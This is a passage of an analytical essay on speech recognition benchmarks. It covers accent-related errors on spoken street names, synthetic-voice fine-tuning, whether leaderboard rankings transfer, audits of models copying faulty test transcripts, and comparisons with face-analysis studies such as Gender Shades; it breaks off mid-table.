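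Everyone read the same 29 sentences, so differences in vocabulary or grammar cannot explain the gap. Given this and the many earlier findings of higher error rates for accented speech, the gap is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

The participants also differ from taxi callers in ways that could make the true figures better or worse. All of them could complete an online task in English, so the study leaves out the callers with the least English. Many may never have been to San Francisco, and some were presumably reading "O'Shaughnessy" aloud for the first time. A resident would say it more confidently and often add "Boulevard", a house number or a cross street, all of which would help a recogniser. But people reading from a screen at home speak more clearly than people phoning from a pavement beside traffic.

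### From wrong names to wrong places

A mistranscribed street name matters only if it sends the car to the wrong place, so Zhou and colleagues looked up the transcribed names on a map. They used transcripts from Whisper base, one of the weaker systems.

1. They sent each transcribed name to Google Maps, which returned a location. Google corrects some misspellings, so "Alemony" can still lead to Alemany Boulevard.
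2. They dropped 212 clips, 9% of the total, for which Google found no location.
3. They also dropped six clips where the result was over 20 miles away, on the assumption that a person would notice a destination outside the city.
4. They measured the driving distance between the place the speaker named and the place Google found.

The average distance was 1.26 miles for speakers whose primary language was English and 2.4 miles for other speakers. At the city's taxi fare of $0.65 per fifth of a mile and an average traffic speed of 14 miles per hour, that comes to about $4 and 5 minutes for the first group and $8 and 10 minutes for the second.

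The researchers then estimated the cost to the whole city. San Francisco has over 6,000 taxi trips on a weekday. They assumed that one in three begins with a phone call in which the caller speaks the street name to a machine, which makes 2,000 calls a day, and that every caller is an English speaker with a delay of 5 minutes:

2,000 calls × 261 weekdays × 5 minutes = 2,610,000 minutes = 43,500 hours a year

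At $4 a call, the cost is about $2.1 million a year.

The estimate of two thousand calls a day is plausible. The one-in-three assumption comes from an old survey, done in 2013, in which 36% of frequent riders made most of their bookings by phone, but recent data do not contradict it. SFMTA's *Taxi Outreach Meeting* (2026), a set of slides from the city's transport agency, reports that dispatch was the largest source of trips outside the airport in one week of March 2026. Dispatch peaked at over 150 trips an hour between 10 am and 2 pm, or at least 600 trips in those four hours. Two thousand calls over a whole day is therefore the right order of magnitude, though some dispatched trips may not start with a phone call.

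The other assumptions are much weaker, starting with the 5-minute delay, which Zhou and colleagues apply to every call. In one place they describe the 1.26 miles as the average for a passenger pickup, which would include correct transcripts with a distance of zero. Elsewhere they call the 5 minutes a delay per error and say they scaled it by the error rate, but the calculation contains no error rate. Together AI also describes the 1.26 miles as the distance that results from an error. If that is right, only calls with a wrong street name should count.

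The estimate also doesn't account for any of the checks in a real system. The next table starts from the published figure and changes one assumption at a time. The share of errors that callers notice is invented, to show how much the results depend on it.

| Assumptions | Delay per year |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes for every call, as published | 43,500 hours |
| 5 minutes for each wrong name, 44% of names wrong | 19,140 hours |
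| 5 minutes for each wrong name, 27% wrong, as with Whisper large | 11,745 hours |
| The same, and callers catch four errors in five when the system reads the name back | 2,349 hours |

Zhou and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because many riders are not English speakers and would have longer delays. If every rider were delayed 10 minutes per call, the published figure would double to 87,000 hours. But their estimate is a lower bound only if the other assumptions hold.

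The distance between two places is also only a rough guide to the extra driving. The driver travels almost no extra distance if the wrong address is on the way to the right one, but twice the distance between the two if the driver passes the right address first and has to come back.

The largest unknown is how many taxi callers speak street names to a machine. As evidence of deployment, Zhou and colleagues cite the taxi app Curb, and write that its use of speech models from Deepgram and Google led to an 80% drop in calls transferred to human agents. Twilio's *The future of mobility*, the customer story they cite, credits the drop to a set of features that includes text messaging and automatic call routing. Curb's chief technology officer says in it that a good portion of the company's calls about transport for disabled passengers concern the status of a trip. The story does not mention recognising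 spoken addresses. The 43,500 hours is therefore an estimate of what would happen if the city's taxi companies relied on a weak recogniser without checking its output, and there is no evidence that they do.

The comparison between speakers is more reliable than the total. The assumptions about calls and weekdays do not affect the ratio of 2.4 to 1.26 miles, and the map lookup already allows for small misspellings. But the ratio comes from only a few speakers and one system.

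### Street names in twelve cities

Zhou and colleagues also built a second, harder test called US Streets. They drew 30 street names at random from each of twelve large cities, leaving out numbered streets, and placed them after one of 18 openings such as "Can you pick me up at" or "My place is near". Each of the 360 names has ten recordings, making 3,600 clips from 97 people. None of these people named English as their only primary language, but 72 named it as one of several.

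The Whisper models got about 24% of these names right on average, much worse than on the San Francisco boulevards, where even Whisper base was right about half of the time. They probably did worse partly because a random street is more obscure than a boulevard and this group has no English-only speakers.

The longer openings don't seem to have made the task any easier. "Would you mind picking me up at" strongly suggests a place but, like the hint about an address, doesn't indicate which one. The longer openings would, however, greatly lower the WER. A system that got those seven words right and a one-word street name wrong would have a WER of 12.5% on that clip, compared with 33% for the same mistake in "I'm on Font", although the taxi would have the wrong street name in both cases.

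Some of the errors may also be unavoidable. The names include "Kodiac" in San Jose, "Freemont" and "Kerby" in Phoenix, and "Teri" in Los Angeles, which sound the same as Kodiak, Fremont, Kirby and Terry. For the boulevards, the researchers accepted such variants from their hand-made list, but they don't describe a similar list for the 360 names. If the scoring required the exact spelling, 24% underestimates how often the systems recognized the name correctly.

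A few entries are map labels that a caller would be unlikely to say, such as "Flushing Bay Shoreline" in New York and "LSD Fort Dearborn" in Chicago. The second dataset is therefore a hard test of rare names but doesn't represent taxi requests well. The boulevards represent those requests better, but they are easier to recognize than a city's full range of streets.

### Training on synthetic pronunciations

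The researchers then tried to reduce the errors by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small number of new examples. Recording many people saying every street name in a city would be expensive, so they used XTTS, a free program that clones a voice from a short recording and generates speech in that voice from new text.

They first cloned the voices of people who spoke English with a foreign accent and had the clones say new English sentences, but this failed because the accents disappeared. The clone of a German speaker kept the sound of the voice but had an American accent. XTTS seemed to apply a standard accent for each language.

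They turned this fault to their advantage with the following procedure.

1. Choose a recording of someone speaking, say, Spanish from Common Voice.
2. Clone the voice and have it speak a Spanish sentence that contains a street name, such as "Estoy en Washington". XTTS then tends to pronounce "Washington" as a Spanish word.
3. Cut out the part of the audio with the street name, and check it by ear.
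4. Repeat with other voices, and in all 16 languages that the method supports.
5. Fine-tune Whisper base on the resulting clips.

The training set had fewer than 1,000 clips. Two voices in each of 16 languages, saying 29 names each, would make 928.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on the real recordings from San Francisco. Relative to the original model, its accuracy rose by 60% for the multilingual speakers and by 116% for those who had not named English. The paper's introduction describes the 60% as an improvement in the error rate, but it is a relative gain in accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises by 60% from 40%, it reaches 64%, and the error rate falls from 60% to 36%, a 40% cut. Accuracy for the non-English group more than doubled, so the original model must have got fewer than half of their street names right.

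These are large gains from a small amount of free data, and they appeared in Whisper models of every size and among speakers of languages that XTTS does not support, such as Vietnamese. The researchers also trained 16 models on one language each, and none was better for speakers of its training language than for others. Training on all the languages together worked best.

This pattern suggests that most of the gain came from learning the 29 names rather than accents. Fine-tuning used the same street names as the test, spoken by different voices. Afterwards, the model presumably favours "Sloat" and "Arguello" heavily, much as if it had a list of the names, and no longer has to recognise them as unfamiliar words.

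Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper base on synthetic clips of street names other than the 29 boulevards. Average accuracy on the boulevards rose from a little over 40% to 46%, which they describe as largely unchanged. If the model had learned in general how people with different first languages pronounce English names, it should have improved much more.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the model improved more for speakers on whom it had originally done worst. Original accuracy explained 18.5% of the variation in improvement between speakers. This pattern would appear to some extent even if the training had done nothing useful, so it is only limited encouragement for people with low accuracy. Each speaker has only 29 clips, so a low score is partly bad luck, and the next model is likely to do better on that speaker for this reason alone. Speakers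 who start with a high score also have less room to improve and more room to get worse. A fair test would choose the worst-served speakers from one set of clips and measure their improvement on another.

Failure on unseen names matters less in this application than in most, because a city knows its street names in advance and a company can generate clips for all of them. But the method has only been tried with 29 names, and a city with 2,000 would need 64,000 clips to have 32 of each. The company would have to check them or accept some faulty ones. A larger set of names would also contain more similar ones for the model to confuse. Zhou and colleagues report no results on ordinary speech after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model may transcribe "phone" as "Font".

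Synthetic data looks less helpful in research on children's speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper small on up to 16,000 utterances in cloned children's voices. Adding these to real training recordings left the error rate almost unchanged. They also found that training on each sentence in many voices helped more than training on a wider range of text, which fits the approach of having dozens of voices say each street name. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that simplified synthetic accents may miss the variety among real speakers. Synthetic clips therefore seem most useful where real ones don't exist, as with most street names.

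### Newer systems

The fifteen systems were on the market by February 2026, and some were already old then. Better ones have come out since, so the best recognisers of December 2026 would probably fail on fewer than 44% of the same clips. Nobody seems to have published results for newer systems on either dataset.

Related tests suggest that speech recognisers still struggle with names, though less so in ordinary sentences. Mansoor and colleagues compared names with other words in dictated messages. Six of their systems got 81% to 95% of the names right, and 88% to 97% of the other words. The gap ranged from 1.7 points for a version of Gemini to 9.7 points for Deepgram, and for the two Gemini versions it was small enough to be due to chance. These messages contain far more context than "I'm on Sloat". Complete postal addresses were much harder for the systems tested on VoiceCodeBench.

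The terms of access may be one reason for the lack of new results. Hugging Face, which hosts the San Francisco recordings, requires users to share their contact details and accept conditions that forbid commercial use, including product development. Companies that sell recognisers therefore can't use the clips to improve their products. The page showed 48 downloads in a month.

The public version also differs from the version used in the study, because some participants did not want their recordings released. It has 92 speakers, 47 from the original study and 45 new ones. Of the 92, 14 did not name English as a primary language, compared with ten in the study. A fair comparison between a newer system and Whisper large requires running both on the public clips, because the published error rate of 27% comes from a partly different group of speakers.

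## Whether a better score means a better system

The main reason to expect newer recognisers to do better on San Francisco's street names is that they score better on benchmarks, but nobody could work out from those scores how many names a system will get wrong.

Ranking systems by their benchmark scores is a weaker use of the scores than predicting error rates. It requires that if system A scores better than system B on the benchmark, A will also make fewer errors in deployment. It does not require that a system with a word error rate (WER) of 5% on the benchmark will have a rate near 5% in deployment. Suppose every system made five times as many errors on phone calls as on audiobooks. The audiobook scores would badly underestimate the errors on calls, but they would still identify the best system for calls.

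A taxi company needs the level claim to be true if it is deciding whether to let software take bookings unsupervised, and the rank claim if it has already decided to use a recogniser and only has to choose between two.

The sums over strata show when rank carries over. Write a_g and b_g for the error rates of A and B on stratum g, with w_g and p_g for the stratum's share of words in the benchmark and in deployment. Then

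A's lead on the benchmark = Σ w_g (b_g − a_g)

A's lead in deployment = Σ p_g (b_g − a_g)

If system A is better than system B on every kind of speech, A ranks higher whatever the mix of speech. But if A is better at read speech and B is better at short commands, the ranking depends on how much of each the mix contains. A benchmark ranking therefore carries over to other mixes to the extent that the better system is better on every kind of speech.

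### Evidence from image recognition

Some of the best evidence for the rank claim comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one collection of images, then measured each model's accuracy on new images from the same collection and on images from a different source. They tested more than 3,000 models, from large neural networks to much older and simpler methods.

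Accuracy usually fell on the images from the different source, but it fell in a regular way. Across models, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%. With the invented values a = 1 and b = −0.5, the line gives these results.

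| Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 10% | 22% |
| 95% | 87% | 5% | 13% |
| 97.5% | 93% | 2.5% | 7% |

Error rates more than double, so the level claim fails, but the order of the models stays the same.

The next table shows how well a line fitted the models in several of the experiments. R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line explains, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

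| Trained and first tested on | Then tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tiny photos of ten kinds of object | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from automatic cameras, models already trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
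| The same wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most encouraging evidence about particular users, because the researchers scored each model by its accuracy in the world region where it did worst.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this pattern. In one experiment, models had to say whether a patch of breast tissue contained a tumour, using images from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the new one. The pattern also failed to hold when random noise was added to the CIFAR-10 photos.

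Models that score higher on the original test can do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data and nuisance features (properties of the input with no bearing on the right answer) can together cause this negative correlation.

Even where the line fits well, it is a poor guide to choosing between models with similar scores. If the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of one unit on the stretched scale, an R² of 0.995 leaves a typical deviation of 0.07 units from the line, or about 0.7 percentage points for a model near 95% accuracy. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026. A relationship as tight as the one for CIFAR-10 could therefore separate a strong recogniser from a weak one, but it could not separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

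The image models were also more alike than speech recognisers are, because most models within each experiment learned from the same images. When some had learned from other photos first, as in the wildlife experiment, they could match the other models' accuracy on the original cameras but differ from them on the new ones. Speech companies train on different recordings, and many don't say which.

### Hardt's case for benchmarks as ranking tools

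In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that introduces his book on the subject, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do. He argues that they have still driven progress because they put models in the right order, and that order holds beyond the benchmark itself.

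His best example is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web images to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy itself does not transfer in this way, even between similar datasets.

An early speech recognition benchmark produced a useful ranking of methods. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, describes a 1987 benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which the most advanced AI systems of the time could not beat simple statistical methods. The ranking lasted, since Microsoft's 2016 recogniser still used the statistical approach.

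Hardt thinks model rankings have become less stable, for reasons that also apply to speech. Models now train on huge amounts of web data, so nobody outside the company knows how much of a model's training data resembles the test. He compares this to an exam in which a weaker student may outscore a stronger one by preparing better. He proposes giving every model the same further training on the task before testing it. Researchers could do this with recognisers that anyone can download, but not with commercial services that only accept audio and return text.

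He also warns about benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a weak model can change the order of the top ones. The leaderboard's macro-average avoids this problem because it averages error rates, which do not depend on which other systems are entered. But the average does depend on which test sets it includes and how hard they are. A system that halves its error rate on clean audiobooks, from 1.2% to 0.6%, lowers its average across eight sets by less than 0.1 percentage points. Going from 10.9% to 10.3% on earnings calls would lower the average by the same amount, though it is a much smaller relative improvement.

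### The same systems on short and long recordings

The leaderboard allows a direct test of the rank claim for speech, because many systems appear in more than one of its tracks. Eleven systems are in both the short-clip and long-recording tables that Srivastav and colleagues published in March 2026. Seven are open, meaning anyone can download them, and four are commercial services.

| System | Type | Short clips | Long recordings | Place among the eleven on long recordings |
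|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Open | 5.42% | 9.73% | 5 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Open | 5.63% | 11.2% | 8 (tied) |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Commercial | 5.83% | 7.32% | 1 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | Commercial | 6.21% | 8.34% | 2 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | Open | 6.32% | 10.7% | 6 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | Commercial | 6.91% | 8.80% | 3 |
| RevAI Fusion | Commercial | 7.12% | 9.54% | 4 |
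| Distil-Whisper Large v3.5 | Open | 7.21% | 11.7% | 10 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | Open | 7.40% | 12.9% | 11 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Open | 7.44% | 11.2% | 8 (tied) |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 Turbo | Open | 7.83% | 11.0% | 7 |

ElevenLabs' system ranked seventh on the full short-clip leaderboard and first on long recordings. Cohere's ranked first on short clips and fifth among the thirteen systems in the long-recording table. The rank correlation between short-clip and long-recording error rates is about 0.5, but with only eleven systems, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.85.

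Someone who picked Cohere's system, the short-clip winner, to transcribe long recordings would get a third more errors than with ElevenLabs' system. Cohere's error rate of 9.73% is only slightly better than the eleven systems' average of 10.2%, so picking one of them at random would have worked nearly as well. The short-clip scores are still useful for separating these systems from much weaker ones.

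The changes in rank follow a pattern. The four commercial systems are in the same order in both tracks, and on long recordings all four beat all seven open ones. This looks like the result for wildlife photos, where models with different training followed different lines, so a score predicted rank within a group but not between groups. The evidence is modest, because four systems would keep the same order by chance one time in 24.

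Srivastav and colleagues do not know why the commercial systems do better on long recordings, but suggest that the companies may have tuned them for particular kinds of recording. Systems also differ in how much audio they process at once, how they divide a long recording and how they handle hesitations. Some of the difference may therefore come from the software around the recogniser and not from how well it recognises words. The two tracks share some material, including TED talks and earnings calls.

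Changing the language also changes how the systems rank. The best of Meta's Omnilingual models, which cover more than 1,600 languages, was 53rd on short English clips but sixth of the thirteen systems in the published table for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B was joint fifth in English but twelfth in that table.

### Private recordings

In May 2026 the leaderboard added private recordings, which developers cannot download, from two companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. The eleven sets total about 30 hours, two thirds of it conversation and the rest read aloud. The speakers have American, British, Australian, Canadian or Indian accents. Hugging Face runs each system on the recordings and publishes only averages, such as one for all conversational sets and one for all non-American accents, so that developers cannot tune a system to one supplier or accent.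 Visitors can include the private recordings in the ranking, and a column then shows how many places each system has moved.

Appen (2026) reports that IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B ranked first on the public recordings, with a WER of 5.33%. When the private recordings were included, Zoom's Scribe v1 rose from fourth to first, at 6.24%, and IBM's system fell to second.

That is a small change at the top, partly because the private recordings have little weight in the average. They are added as two columns, one for scripted speech and one for conversation, which would make up a fifth of the average alongside eight public sets. Zoom's scores fit this, since eight sets at its March average of 5.47% and two at its private average of 9.12% give 6.2%.

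The ranking changes more on the private recordings alone. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B came first with an error rate of 8.46%, followed by AssemblyAI's Universal 3 Pro with 8.81% and Zoom's system. In March, AssemblyAI's system was not in the top ten for short clips. The lowest error rate on the private recordings is also more than three points higher than the lowest on the public ones, so public scores don't predict the level of error here either.

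Appen presents these shifts as a sign that some public scores exaggerate how well a model generalises. They may be, but a system can also move down because the private sets contain more conversation and more accents, and it is weaker on those. Changing how much each type of speech counts would produce such shifts even if no developer had ever looked at a test set. To find out whether systems have adapted to the public tests, researchers have to look at cases where the correct transcript is not the one that scores highest.

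### Three tests for benchmark optimisation

Benchmark optimisation means score gains that come from fitting a test set's peculiarities and do not carry over to new audio. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested eleven widely used open models for it. They work at Hume AI, a voice technology company that also runs a speech benchmark with private recordings. They found or created places where the audio does not support the reference transcript, or could be transcribed in more than one way, and counted how often a model wrote the reference version anyway.

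| Test | What the audio contains | What the reference transcript has |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | "Thank you, Mr President" | "Mr President" |
| Silenced number | "we also had", a silence, "international US experts" | "we also had 50 international US experts" |
| Spelling variant | A word that sounds the same either way | "any one" in some clips, "anyone" in others |

VoxPopuli, the European Parliament set, has many mistakes in its reference transcripts. To find them, the researchers compared the output of four of the models and flagged each place where all four agreed on wording that differed from the reference. They flagged 1,113 places in 745 test clips, which was 40% of the clips. The flagged words made up about 3% of all reference words. In a sample that people had also corrected, 93% of the flagged changes matched a human correction.

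The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, repeated the wrong reference in 18 to 30% of the flagged places. The other five had error rates of 6.5% or more and repeated it in at most 10%.

The result may be partly circular, because four of the five models with low rates made up the panel that did the flagging. The researchers scored each of those four only on places that the other three had flagged, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The human corrections are a better check. On those, the same six models repeated the mistake in 38 to 52% of cases, and the other five did so in 7 to 19%. Whisper Large v3, which was not on the panel, had one of the lowest rates under both methods.

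The VoxPopuli transcripts systematically leave out the "thank you" that many speakers open with. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird describe an example in which six of the eleven models also left it out, although it is audible. The models could recognize the phrase. When the researchers cut clips of this kind down to the opening words, NVIDIA's Parakeet wrote the "thank you" every time and Cohere's model wrote it 94% of the time. Neither model ever wrote it on the full clips.

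Other copied mistakes are more harmful. In one clip, a speaker mentions more than 1,600 amendments, but the reference transcript has "more than 1 amendments". Four models also wrote "1" or "one".

**Silenced numbers.** The researchers silenced every occurrence of a spoken number in a clip, along with 0.12 seconds on each side. A model that relies only on the audio should rarely produce the exact value. On LibriSpeech, some of the top models produced it in 30 to 40% of cases.

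Part of that is ordinary guessing from the surrounding words, and the language prior can be good at this, especially for a book that the model has read. To separate the two, the researchers calculated how much the audio raised the probability of the missing number:

lift = [log P(number | audio) − log P(number | silence)] / number of characters

One test compared original VoxPopuli clips with synthetic voices reading the same sentences. The voice should make no difference, because it carries no information about an inaudible number. But for Cohere's model, the lift was 1.52 per character with the original recordings and 0.54 with a generic voice. For a four-character number, that makes the right answer about fifty times as likely with the original recording. Canary Qwen, Phi-4 and Boson AI's Higgs Audio showed smaller differences in the same direction, and Whisper showed the opposite. The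 test is strong evidence against Cohere's model and weaker evidence against most of the rest.

LibriSpeech's references sometimes have "any one" and sometimes "anyone", following the printed books. Each model's score was its accuracy on whichever form it matched less often, so a model that always wrote one form would score 0%, and one that chose at random would score about 50%. Eight of the eleven models scored above 50%. Six did so on a similar test with "Mr", the form in VoxPopuli, and "Mister", the form in LibriSpeech, and some reached about 90%.

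Whether a transcript has "any one" or "anyone" makes no difference to someone ordering a taxi, but it counts as two word errors unless the normalisation rules remove it. A model could learn from old-fashioned wording that an old-fashioned spelling is likely, and matching the spelling of each clip would improve its score without making it any better at understanding speech. "Mr" and "Mister" are more revealing, because matching them requires a model to distinguish one dataset from the other.

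### How wrong references penalise a faithful transcriber

If 3% of the words in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts are wrong, a model that writes exactly what people said will have a WER of about 3%, because each mistake in the references counts as an error. A model can score much below that only by copying the mistakes.

This can put the worse of two systems first. Take a test with 10,000 reference words, 300 of them wrong, and two invented systems.

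| | Faithful system | Fitted system |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine errors on the 9,700 correct reference words | 250 | 300 |
| Wrong references repeated | 0 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Errors counted by the benchmark | 250 + 300 = 550 | 300 + 210 = 510 |
| Benchmark WER | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| Actual errors | 250 | 300 + 90 = 390 |
| Actual error rate | 2.5% | 3.9% |

The fitted system makes over half as many errors again as the faithful one and has the better score.

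Lebryk and colleagues made real models more accurate in a way that worsened their benchmark scores. They identified a pattern of internal activity that benchmark audio triggers in a model, and removed it while the model transcribed the flagged clips. Three models (Cohere's, Canary and Parakeet) stopped repeating about nine in ten of the wrong references, and a fourth, IBM's Granite, stopped repeating almost half. WER rose when measured against the original references but fell by 25 to 40% when measured against the corrected ones.

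The effect on the leaderboard is probably small. Cohere's model repeats 30% of the wrong references and Whisper Large v3 about 2%. With 3% of the words affected, copying gives Cohere's model an advantage of roughly 0.8 points on VoxPopuli, or 0.1 points on an average of eight sets. In March, 0.1 points separated first place from third, but it would account for only about a twentieth of the two-point gap between Whisper and Cohere's model. The other test sets may contain similar peculiarities, but the audit covered only VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech.

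### Fresh recordings

If the models had simply learned to transcribe parliamentary speech in the style of official records, they would do so for any parliamentary speech. To test this, the researchers followed VoxPopuli's original procedure with European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after every model's training had ended. The new reference transcripts had the same kinds of mistakes, such as missing courtesies. For LibriSpeech, the researchers collected audiobooks by 14 volunteers who had only recently started reading for LibriVox.

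The table shows how often each model repeated a wrong reference on the original VoxPopuli clips, on the same clips with eight seconds of unrelated conversation added at the end, and on the new Parliament recordings.

| Model | VoxPopuli | VoxPopuli with conversation added | New Parliament recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21% | 3% | 17% |
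| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

Of the six models that copied most on VoxPopuli, all but Phi-4 copied less on the new recordings. The average gap between those six and the other five shrank from about 17 points to 4, partly because four of those five copied more on the new recordings. This suggests that the flagged places in the two collections differ somewhat in kind. Some may be places where the words are hard to hear.

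The added conversation is a cleaner comparison because the speech to be transcribed is identical. It cut the rate to 6% or less for all six models except Granite. The researchers also cloned the voices of the June speakers and added either a piece of VoxPopuli or other speech to the end of each synthetic clip. With VoxPopuli added, five models repeated 4 to 10 points more of the wrong references. If a model had only learned a wrong rule about how people speak in parliaments, audio at the end of a clip would not change how it transcribed the start, so these models seem to recognise the sound of the benchmark.

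Nobody has established why the models copy the habits of the test transcripts. VoxPopuli's training transcripts presumably share those habits, so a model trained on them could learn to drop "thank you" without ever seeing the test. In the version that Hugging Face distributes, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion, but the models copied no more on those speakers than on the rest (22% against 26%). Another possible cause, which Lebryk and colleagues mention, is that developers choose between versions of a model by benchmark score. They also note that most of the models that copied a lot had trained on under a million hours of speech, against 40 million for Qwen3-ASR. The audit contains no evidence that any company made its model copy the transcripts on purpose.

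The narrow trigger is mostly good for callers. Someone phoning a taxi company does not sound like a VoxPopuli clip, so the model will probably transcribe "thank you" correctly. But the operator can conclude less from the score, because some of the difference between two systems appears only on the test recordings.

### The leaderboard's response

In addition to the private recordings, Hugging Face added a "Benchmark fitting" tab to the leaderboard. The tab shows how often each model repeats errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts and how closely it matches each public dataset's spelling. Hugging Face also worked with Hume AI on the account of the audit published in August 2026. The researchers advise makers of future benchmarks to separate training and test recordings by date or speaker rather than randomly splitting one collection. Zhong and Bezzam describe a later addition, the test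 of exact values on which Whisper and Parakeet had nearly equal WERs but very different results.

In May, the default average left out the private recordings, so visitors who changed no settings saw a ranking based only on public recordings. Developers who wanted to top that ranking still had a strong incentive to tune their systems to the public recordings.

They are left out because of a conflict of interest. In a comment under Hugging Face's announcement, the researcher Wei Chu pointed out that the two companies supplying the private sets also sell speech data to developers for training. Appen (2026) describes itself as a leading provider of data for AI and counts technology companies among its customers. A developer who buys training recordings from Appen gets speech that Appen's usual contributors recorded to its usual standards, so the developer's system may do better on Appen's test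 recordings. Chu also remarked that makers of free datasets have no sales teams to get their recordings onto the leaderboard.

Eric Bezzam of Hugging Face agreed with the concern and gave it as the reason for the default setting. Hugging Face has asked both suppliers not to sell the test recordings, but it acknowledges that training on similar data could still help. It also gives the two suppliers equal weight in the private average, which halves the benefit of training on data from one supplier but does not limit the benefit for a developer who buys from both.

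Keeping test sets private also makes their errors harder to find. Researchers could audit VoxPopuli and find the mistakes in its references because the recordings and transcripts are public. Hugging Face says it checked the private sets carefully for mismatched transcripts, but outsiders cannot listen to the recordings to confirm that a system with a higher WER on those sets actually made more errors.

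## Hidden failures in face analysis, medicine and language models

Researchers in other fields have run into the same problems, and their tests are often easier to interpret than speech tests because many of their questions have a yes-or-no answer.

### Who is pictured

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products that label a photographed face as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and the tests took place in April and May 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing collections of faces. In one, the US government benchmark IJB-A, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

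They then built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker.

| Group | Share of people | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
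|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Random guessing would get half of the faces wrong, so an error rate of a third is very poor. Splitting people by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women.

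The overall error rate depends on the mix of faces, just as a word error rate depends on the mix of speech. If each product's error rate for each group stayed the same but the groups appeared in the same proportions as in IJB-A, the overall rates would be 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. The real rates on IJB-A would probably be higher, because its photos vary more in pose and lighting.

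Photo quality could be a confounder, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament has light- and dark-skinned members and consistent portraits. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, so its true error rate for them could be as high as 11%. Even so, differences between countries' photos clearly don't explain the whole gap. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that are rare in the training data could also play a part.

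The set has one photo per person and about 270 darker-skinned women, so a few unusual people could not have produced the result, although they could have in some of the speech studies.

### False matches in face recognition

Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photos show the same person. The software gives each pair a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, where the software links two different people, but increases misses, where it fails to link two photos of the same person.

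NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives false match rates for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics. NIST set the algorithm's threshold for a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The other rates in the table are for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

| Pairs compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Nominal rate | 1 in 33,000 |
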